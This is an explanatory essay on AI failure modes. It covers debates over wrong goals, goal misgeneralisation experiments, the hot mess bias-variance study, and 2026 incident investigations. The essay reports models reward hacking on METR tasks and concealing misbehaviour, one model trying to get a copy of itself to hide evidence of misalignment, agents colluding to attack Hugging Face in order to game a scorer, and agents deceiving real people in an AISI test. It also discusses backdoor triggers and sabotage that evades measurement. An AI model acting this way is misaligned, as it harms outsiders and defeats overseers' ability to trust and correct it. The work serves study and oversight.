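Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is easy, and that the hard part is how the AI classifies them. In his example, trainers show an AI three smiles labeled as good examples and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labeled as bad ones. Later the AI meets new things, including both smiles and smileys. One rule counts only the smiles as good, and another also counts the smileys. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, and an AI that follows the second can still tell a smiley from a person.

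There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the eighteen new things into good and bad, and all of them fit the fifteen labels. Any learning system has to prefer some of these to others, and it may favor a rule that its trainers would not find natural. A more intelligent AI could more easily work out which rule the trainers had in mind, but it would act on that rule only if its training had made it care about the rule.

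Hibbard answered that people mostly agree on how to classify things, and depend on this agreement whenever they talk to each other. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley is not a human being. By then he had also changed his design. In his 2004 version, one set of learning processes continually learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises.

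Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's new design and the old one. If the AI learns from agreement, he argued, it could fill the galaxy with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". His argument skips a step, because the new design counts agreement only from things it already recognises as human, so the AI would first have to mistake the speakers for people. But the design is circular, since the people the AI recognises help it decide who counts as a person. An early mistake could therefore reinforce itself. The new design is probably safer than the old one as long as its makers notice each mistake while they can still correct it.

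Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 paper. He thought no one could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so the best people could do was make a friendly outcome more likely.

He also challenged Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of his idea, in which the AI recognises human emotions as accurately as any human and follows several other rules. One rule gives dead people the lowest possible happiness score, so the AI has no reason to kill the unhappy. Another combines people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so the AI has no reason to increase or reduce the number of people just to raise the total. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

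Hibbard's rules concede much of Yudkowsky's point. An AI that kills unhappy people to raise average happiness understands happiness. Hibbard evidently thought such an AI was possible and needed a rule to stop it, so he can't have believed that every disastrous goal is a failure of intelligence.

### Whether such an AI would be too defective to be dangerous

Loosemore found Hibbard's objection reasonable and developed it into a general argument. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. In another version, the AI rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes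 the same thing superintelligent.

Loosemore argues that a superintelligent AI would know that some of its concepts are vague, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, and that it sometimes has to stop a search before finishing it. In his scenario, its programmers tell it that the drip is nothing like what they intended and that a design error has probably led it to a false conclusion. The disaster happens only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. That reply assumes that once the AI has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. Loosemore called this assumption the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.

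An AI that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contradict itself. Loosemore did not expect an AI to become powerful in that state. He thought even the worst-designed one would notice the problem and redesign itself to be safe.

He blamed the doomsday stories on one picture of how an AI works, in which explicit symbols stand for things in the world, explicit statements describe the AI's goals, and the AI maximises a number. He preferred designs in which a very large number of weak constraints interact, so that no single statement controls the system's goals. He observed that nobody had built a system of the first kind with anything like human ability, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of the second. This is a fair point against confident predictions about the first kind, but it is less reassuring about the second, because people often understand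 what others want and harm them anyway.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings, reached a similar conclusion from the small-target argument. He reasoned that an AI would have to get many difficult things right to take over the world, and could do so only if its makers had made it that capable. Makers with this much skill would be very unlikely to fail to make it do what they meant. He concluded that almost all dangerous AIs would be ones that malicious people had deliberately made dangerous.

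Kruel also argued that each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean. He asked when this trend was supposed to reverse and produce software that had a superhuman understanding of what people mean but was worse than every earlier program at doing what they mean.

This extends the original claim from hostile AIs to AIs with the wrong goal. If Loosemore and Kruel are right, a project that gets its AI's goal wrong will usually have gotten the AI's intelligence wrong too, and the AI won't work.

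### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Loosemore argued his case online before his paper appeared, and Rob Bensinger answered it in 2013. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant, perhaps better than they did, but said it would act on that understanding only if its goal required it to. A con man may understand exactly what his victim hopes for and use that to take the victim's money.

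Bensinger thought that telling an AI to do what its makers mean is difficult because they have to write that goal early in its development, when neither they nor the AI fully understands what "do what we mean" involves. They can't ask the later superintelligence how to write it. By the time the AI fully understands the instruction, it will already be following whatever they managed to write.

Kruel argued that an AI has to work as intended to be intelligent at all. Bensinger replied that a device can partly work as intended, and that every failed device has done some of what its makers intended. A car with faulty brakes, for example, may have an excellent engine. He also argued that intelligence is useful for almost every goal while benevolence is useful for very few, so an AI with a slightly faulty goal has a reason to become more intelligent but not to become kinder.

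Loosemore's argument about fallibility needs a separate answer, and *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of his paper, includes a helpful one. An AI could be as humble as anyone about its beliefs and still have no way to be *mistaken* about its goal, so doubting its own reasoning need not lead it to doubt its goal. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble the examples in its training data as closely as possible. The programmers may convince it that they never wanted this, but the drip would still be a good way to achieve that goal.

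The two sides also disagree about whether a check on the AI's plans would help, and each is right about a different kind of check. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains without doing so. His objection holds if the rule is "do nothing until the programmers approve", because rewiring them without approval breaks the rule. But if the goal is "get as much approval as possible", Yudkowsky is right, because rewiring them is an effective way to achieve it. Which of these an AI follows depends on what its builders wrote or what it learned from them.

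Each side must assume something about how the AI works. Loosemore must assume that the AI already cares what its makers intended, since otherwise their protest gives it no reason to change course. Kruel must assume that making an AI capable takes largely the same skill as making it do what people mean. Bensinger and Yudkowsky must assume that the AI's goal can stay fixed while its understanding grows, and that nobody notices the problem and corrects it in time.

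Kruel said he would fully agree with the Institute about the danger if he accepted that a seed AI could make itself superhumanly powerful in a very short time. He rejected that premise, and expected that any such AI would start interfering with what its makers wanted well before it could deceive or overpower them, so they would notice.

Both sides were mostly arguing about machines that nobody had built. But researchers can use much simpler systems to test whether a system can keep its skill while it pursues the wrong goal.

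### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists this among the alignment failures that can happen despite good human intentions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an AI to play CoinRun, a simple computer game in which a character runs and jumps through automatically generated levels, avoiding monsters and pits, to reach a coin. They rewarded the AI for getting the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

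The researchers then tested the AI on levels where the coin was somewhere else. It still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always led to the same reward, so the AI could not learn from it which goal its makers meant. Yudkowsky's two rules for sorting smiles had the same problem. Better wording would not have helped, because the reward was already correct: the AI received it only for getting the coin.

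In another of their games, the AI needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were more chests than keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. Collecting keys had been a means to opening chests, but the AI had learned to pursue it for its own sake. The makers of the car painter made this mistake on purpose, but here it arose during training without anyone intending it.

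A CoinRun project would have looked like a complete success until somebody moved the coin, because the AI had no bug and scored well. Mistakes in AI projects therefore don't always lead to crashes. This one was easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the AI went for it much more reliably.

Loosemore could object that the CoinRun AI understood nothing. It had never needed to pay attention to the coin, and nobody could have explained to it what the coin was for. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can run and jump skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that an AI which understands what its makers want will do something else.

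Language models are a better test of that, because people can question them. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated on some programming tasks and, when asked afterwards, acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted. As Bensinger's argument predicts, o3 could describe what the user wanted but had not acted on it. This example is a much weaker case than the superintelligence with a dopamine drip, because o3's later answer doesn't prove that it had the user's wish in mind while cheating.

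Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from data that fits two lessons equally well. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then behaved on unrelated topics as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told this model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film.

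The examples in the Terminator training were all benevolent, but they fitted both "be benevolent" and "be the Terminator", and the model learned something closer to the second. It could make this mistake only because it knew the films quite well. Kruel expected makers who succeeded with an AI's intelligence to succeed with its goals too, but here the model's knowledge gave it another way to learn the wrong goal.

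The easy fix for CoinRun may also work less well for language models. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere helped a great deal because they contradicted the wrong lesson. The harmless examples that Dubiński and colleagues mixed into their training data mostly hid the bad lesson from ordinary tests. A model that can distinguish many kinds of situation can learn to behave differently in each, so good examples may limit where a bad lesson applies without replacing it.

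These experiments rule out the strong version of Loosemore's and Kruel's position, which holds that a system that gets its goal badly wrong must also be bad at everything else. They don't show how often goals fail while skill survives, because the researchers either designed the training data to produce the effect or went looking for it. The GPT-2 sign error was unplanned, and the model stayed fluent while its goal was reversed, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

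### Failing incompetently and failing competently

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, distinguishes *benign* from *malign* failures of trained systems. In a benign failure, a system meets something unfamiliar and handles it badly, as when an image recogniser mistakes a bus for an ostrich. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently, but towards a goal its users do not want.

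Christiano's terms sound like Bostrom's, but Bostrom sorts failures by how much damage they do, and Christiano sorts them by what the system is doing. In Christiano's sense, an AI that runs past a coin has failed malignly even though nobody was hurt, while a driverless car that fails to see a pedestrian in fog has failed benignly, even if the pedestrian dies.

Malign failures in this sense include both wrong-goal failure and hostility, since in both cases the system competently pursues something people do not want. Benign failures are closer to non-working failure, but they can also happen in a system that usually works well.

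The distinction is useful mainly because the same precautions don't work equally well against both. Suppose a company has a second program check everything its AI does, and the checker misses one error in a hundred. If the AI makes 1,000 random mistakes a year, about ten will get through. An AI pursuing the wrong goal may do much worse, because it has a reason to find out which errors the checker misses and make those.

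## How present AI systems fail

A company that uses such a checker would want to know whether its AI is more likely to blunder or to pursue a wrong goal. Some researchers think blunders are more likely, and will remain so in much more capable AIs.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Stories like the one about the car painter assume that an intelligent AI will pursue its goal consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, questioned this assumption in an essay. He called such consistency *supercoherence*, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, he wrote, yet their goals are inconsistent and keep changing, and they constantly sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the *hot mess theory*.

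He tested it by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them drew up lists of organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

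The survey, which Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot, measured the opinions of a small and rather similar group. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several things, including how well a single fixed goal would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does very well on the first point because it has only one goal. A large company has many goals but may still pursue each of them effectively. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. Crows, for example, may be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand less of what they do.

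Even if the theory is right, intelligent AIs may still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein noted that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one system has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and applies only 30%. The second is much less coherent, but its effective capability is 30, compared with 9 for the first.

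A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the essay's argument needed the premise that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Humans are a counterexample, because they have driven many simpler creatures to extinction, and the raters tended to judge smarter creatures less coherent than simpler ones. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, another reply, proposed asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

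Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent AIs to do some harm, which he compared to industrial accidents and misinformation. But he thought this harm was less likely to surprise people. An AI with a subtly wrong goal may seem cooperative until the goal conflicts with what people want, whereas an incoherent AI would be obviously incoherent at every stage of its development.

### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped test the theory directly on AI systems in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into *bias*, which is the same every time, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next.

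Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system answers 14, 14, 14, 14 and another answers 6, 14, 6, 14. Every answer is wrong by 4, so both systems have a mean squared error of 16. The first system's average answer is 14, so its squared bias is (14 − 10)², or 16, and its variance is zero. The second system's average answer is 10, which is correct, so its bias is zero and its variance is 16. The general formulas are

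Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

The first system has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 1. A system that answered 12, 16, 12, 16 would have a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence would be 4/20, or 0.2.

Hägele and colleagues used bias to represent an AI that reliably does the wrong thing, as a system with a wrong goal might, and variance to represent the hot mess. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 30. The larger model has half the total error, but its incoherence is 0.6 instead of 0.4.

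### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of freely available models of different sizes. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, exam questions on many subjects, and 500 problems from real software projects. The researchers also asked the models questions about safety, including how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

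Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took, for every model and task they measured. They call this their most robust result. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its accuracy changed little, but its incoherence was much higher.

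On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked. The researchers chose this example because the answers varied unusually widely. Still, a model with a steady wish to stay in operation would presumably answer more consistently, whether it admitted the wish or hid it.

The larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than the smaller ones on easy exam questions. They were more incoherent on the hardest questions, because bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

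The same thing happened in an artificial task. The researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each model choose its own steps. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AIs will become skilled first and acquire the right goal later, if at all.

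Combining several attempts made the models more coherent. Averaging divides variance by the number of attempts but leaves bias unchanged. If a system has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 4 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a customer's files.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This AI has the right goal and isn't hostile, but it is too powerful to count as a harmless dud. It is closer to the "randomly destructive" AI that Yudkowsky considered in 1999.

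Bias can arise because a model departs from its training goal, or because the training goal departs from what people wanted. As models improve, they should make fewer random errors and follow their training goal more closely, but this does not correct a badly chosen goal. The researchers worried that such goals would eventually account for most of the remaining error, and recommended giving relatively more attention to reward hacking and misspecified goals. They believed that their own tasks contained little misspecification, so their experiments mostly did not test this problem.

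### Objections to the measure

The most detailed criticism came from RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He thought the researchers had defined "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense, then drawn conclusions that depended on the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a model with tiny errors could score as very incoherent if those errors were mostly variance, which is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent.

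He also objected that the summary emphasised the cases in which incoherence rose with model size, although in his reading it fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments. He gave the artificial task little weight because its small models missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were aiming at a different one.

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of this and were revising the work. The researcher said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. The blog post now mostly uses the term "error incoherence". *From drift to hot mess failures* supports the narrower label and says that people had been arguing past each other because one word had too many meanings.

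Other critics focused on what the experiments can establish. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the results have another plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models, so they can't support conclusions about those models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but says that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

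The best defence came from a commenter on RobertM's post. If a very capable system has the wrong goal, it should usually know the best way to pursue that goal, so it should fail in much the same way each time. The CoinRun AI did this when it kept running to the end of the level. A model whose failures vary a lot is therefore somewhat less likely to be skilfully pursuing a wrong goal, though the commenter thought this should count as extremely weak evidence. Another reader pointed out that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, so a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors would look very incoherent by this measure.

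### Whether a rare purposeful failure would register

An AI could behave well in nearly every attempt but deliberately do something terrible once in a thousand. The software tasks illustrate how the measure would treat such an AI. Each task comes with unit tests, small checks that a program either passes or fails.

Suppose a model's program passes one of these tests in 27 of 30 attempts. If each failure counts as an error of 1, the mean error is 0.1. The average result falls short of a perfect score by 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. The other 0.09 is variance, and the incoherence is 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. For any pass rate *p*,

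Error = 1 − *p*

Bias² = (1 − *p*)²

Variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

Incoherence = *p*

The incoherence on a single test is therefore the pass rate. In this example it would be 0.9 whether the model's three failures were careless slips or the same careful act of sabotage repeated. If the model sabotaged one attempt in a thousand and passed the rest, its incoherence would be 0.999. The measure counts a rare purposeful failure as an error, but as an almost entirely random one.

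More mistakes do not necessarily mean more incoherence. If the model failed the same test in 20 of 30 attempts instead of three, its incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.33. One commenter called the main finding, that incoherence rises as tasks get longer, trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but the finding does not follow from that alone.

Bias is not a reliable sign of a wrong goal either. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an incoherence of 0, meaning that all its error is bias, but the cause is a lack of knowledge. A model that behaves perfectly during testing because it is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue a wrong goal makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

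The experiments are therefore good evidence about ordinary errors on long tasks but poor evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. A single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the measure can't distinguish a purposeful failure from a slip. Telling them apart requires looking at what the system was doing when it failed. Several organisations did this in the summer of 2026, with much more capable models than Hägele and colleagues had tested.

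### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, the non-profit that had caught o3 cheating, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

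METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it dug out hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended enormously on what METR did with these attempts:

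| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. At forty hours a week, 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of work, so the middle estimate is not very informative.

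Cheating of this kind is a wrong-goal failure, because the model worked towards a passing score when METR wanted it to solve the task within the rules. But METR's usual method scores a cheating attempt the same as one that made no progress. This is sensible for measuring useful ability, since a fake solution is not useful, but a reader who sees only the 11.3-hour figure will mistake some cheating for inability. A count of failed and wrong-goal outcomes based on scores like these would overcount the failed ones.

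People may have contributed to the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the test software can affect how often a model cheats. The model may also have cheated on some tasks because it was able to cheat but unable to solve them honestly.

METR noted that the model also concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR still found it reassuring that these faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR's view is fair, but catching clumsy concealment is only limited evidence that anyone would catch skilful concealment. METR said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't settle the question.

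OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but it also said the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer programs. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why.

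METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

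The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realised that the weakness each agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods and fail them for cheating. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

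As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put that check into the scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. They spent days on an organised effort, and attacked a real company, because they were wrong about how their work would be scored. A system can evidently be badly mistaken about the facts and still pursue a goal very persistently.

This was also a wrong-goal failure, on a much larger scale than cheating in a coding test. OpenAI was trying to find out whether the agents could do the tasks, but the agents pursued a passing score. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer. Like o3, they could often tell that they were acting outside their task, but did so anyway.

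This explanation does not account as well for why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. Perhaps these agents thought their own tasks were already lost, or had come to treat the group's project as their own.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. This gives some support to the hot mess view, because agents in similar situations behaved differently. But about 700 others went ahead, so the one refusal offers little reassurance.

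The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They covered only 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on LessWrong objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that official accident investigators get.

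### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later the same month. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

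In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the challenge, and deception was a by-product of their persistence. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. On that account, this is another wrong-goal failure, because the makers of the test wanted a solution within the simulated network and the agents pursued one by any route.

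Several human decisions made this more likely. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI had also deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. As Scientific American also reported, the agents did not break out of AISI's isolated environment, because they already had internet access.

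The faulty prompts only partly explain this behavior, since in some runs an agent had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still behaved this way. This weakens the idea that agents act against outsiders only when they have no other option. It is not evidence that agents want to harm people, because an agent may choose a bad approach simply because it looks promising.

AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the person it was deceiving was part of a fictional exercise, it was mistaken about the facts, and its goal may have been close to what the testers wanted. The person would still be in as much danger as if the agent had known they were real.

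AISI's figures also illustrate the problem with measuring incoherence. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. If each run were scored only on whether the agent had stayed within its task, Mythos 5 would pass 34 of 43 times, for an incoherence of 0.79, and GPT-5.6 Sol 34 of 35 times, for 0.97. Both models' failures would look mostly incoherent by this measure, but in the worst run an agent researched real people, made a plan to deceive them and kept adjusting it when it met resistance.

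### Whether the incidents contradict the hot mess theory

The incidents conflict with the theory less than they seem to. An agent can behave consistently within one run but unpredictably across runs, and Hägele and colleagues measured only the variation across runs. They also warned specifically about reward hacking, and most of the behaviour described here is reward hacking or something close to it. The incidents are much harder to reconcile with the broader conclusion that failures of advanced AIs will mostly lack a stable purpose.

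The number of agents may also matter. Separate attempts at an exam question fail independently, so their random errors tend to cancel out. But the agents at OpenAI could read each other's messages, so one agent's idea could become the project of hundreds. One agent assigned jobs to the others, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. The agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. In AISI's test, later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left for them.

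Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this in 2023, when he suggested that organisations might allow many people to act more coherently than any of them could alone, and that the same might be true of AI models working together. If so, experiments on single models will underestimate how coherent a group of them can be. They may also overestimate the number of separate failures, since 700 agents that follow one another into an attack are not 700 independent cases.

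It is hard to say how common purposeful failures are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, so these 44 don't give a failure rate. AISI's test does give one, 10 runs in 122, but it asked agents to behave like attackers, with the filters off and some of the prompts wrong. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but people use these systems so often that even a low rate could produce many failures.

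## What the argument implies for accident risk

The attack on Hugging Face counts as an accident because no person intended the harm, even though hundreds of agents deliberately carried out an organised break-in. AI researchers have used "accident" this broadly for about ten years, and their classifications no longer contrast failure with attack. Researchers usually group breakdowns and wrong goals together as accidents or malfunctions, and treat hostility mainly as something that people build into a system.

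### Where the designer's work goes wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a situation where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where the work went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the whole office about every object it finds. The learning may also go wrong even when the objective is right, as when a robot experimenting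 with mopping puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.

The robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical socket is incompetent, and people who expected botched AIs to be feeble were thinking of mistakes like this. The robot that switches off its vision has found an effective way to earn its reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Better training would presumably keep the mop out of the socket, but it would only make the other robot better at avoiding the sight of mess.

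*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests that all the problems on the 2016 list could count as versions of one instruction, "Do What I Mean". That is true in a way, but grouping them together hides which of the robots would benefit from more training.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) separates problems of *specification*, *robustness* and *assurance*, a division it takes from Ortega and Maini (2018). A robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt has a specification problem if it punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. It has a robustness problem if it breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the machine and safely turn it off. Yudkowsky's nonrecoverable errors are largely failures of assurance.

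### Accident, misuse and structure

AI can cause harm even when it works as intended and nobody uses it maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted the usual division between accidents and misuse but added a *structural* perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways worked as intended but helped to cause the war, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

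AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it made a country's hidden missiles much easier to find, the country might fear losing its ability to strike back, and so attack first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI crashing, pursuing a wrong goal or being hostile. The original claim compares two ways for an AI project to go badly, so it doesn't cover harm from one that goes well.

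Even a simple crash can be hard to classify. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

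In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger use the same crash as an example of human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. They also say engineers clearly need to improve the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right about the brake, that improvement would have made little difference.

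Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes in a large table, with rows that run from present-day AI to an AI that controls the galaxy and columns that show whose action causes the catastrophe. Bugs in the AI, "non-aligned" AI (such as one that turns everything into paperclips) and "wrongly aligned" AI (such as one that covers the universe in smiley faces) have separate columns. "Evil AI" is in the column for AIs aligned with malevolent people, which agrees with the old argument that an AI is hostile only if somebody makes it so. This doesn't make AI much safer, because the table puts an AI that kills people to dominate the world, or for their atoms, under "non-aligned" instead.

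The table also has a column for catastrophes that happen because an AI doesn't exist or act. In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to save people from nanotechnological war, so a seed AI that never worked would have belonged in that column.

The most official classification of AI risks is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is one of the two topics under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

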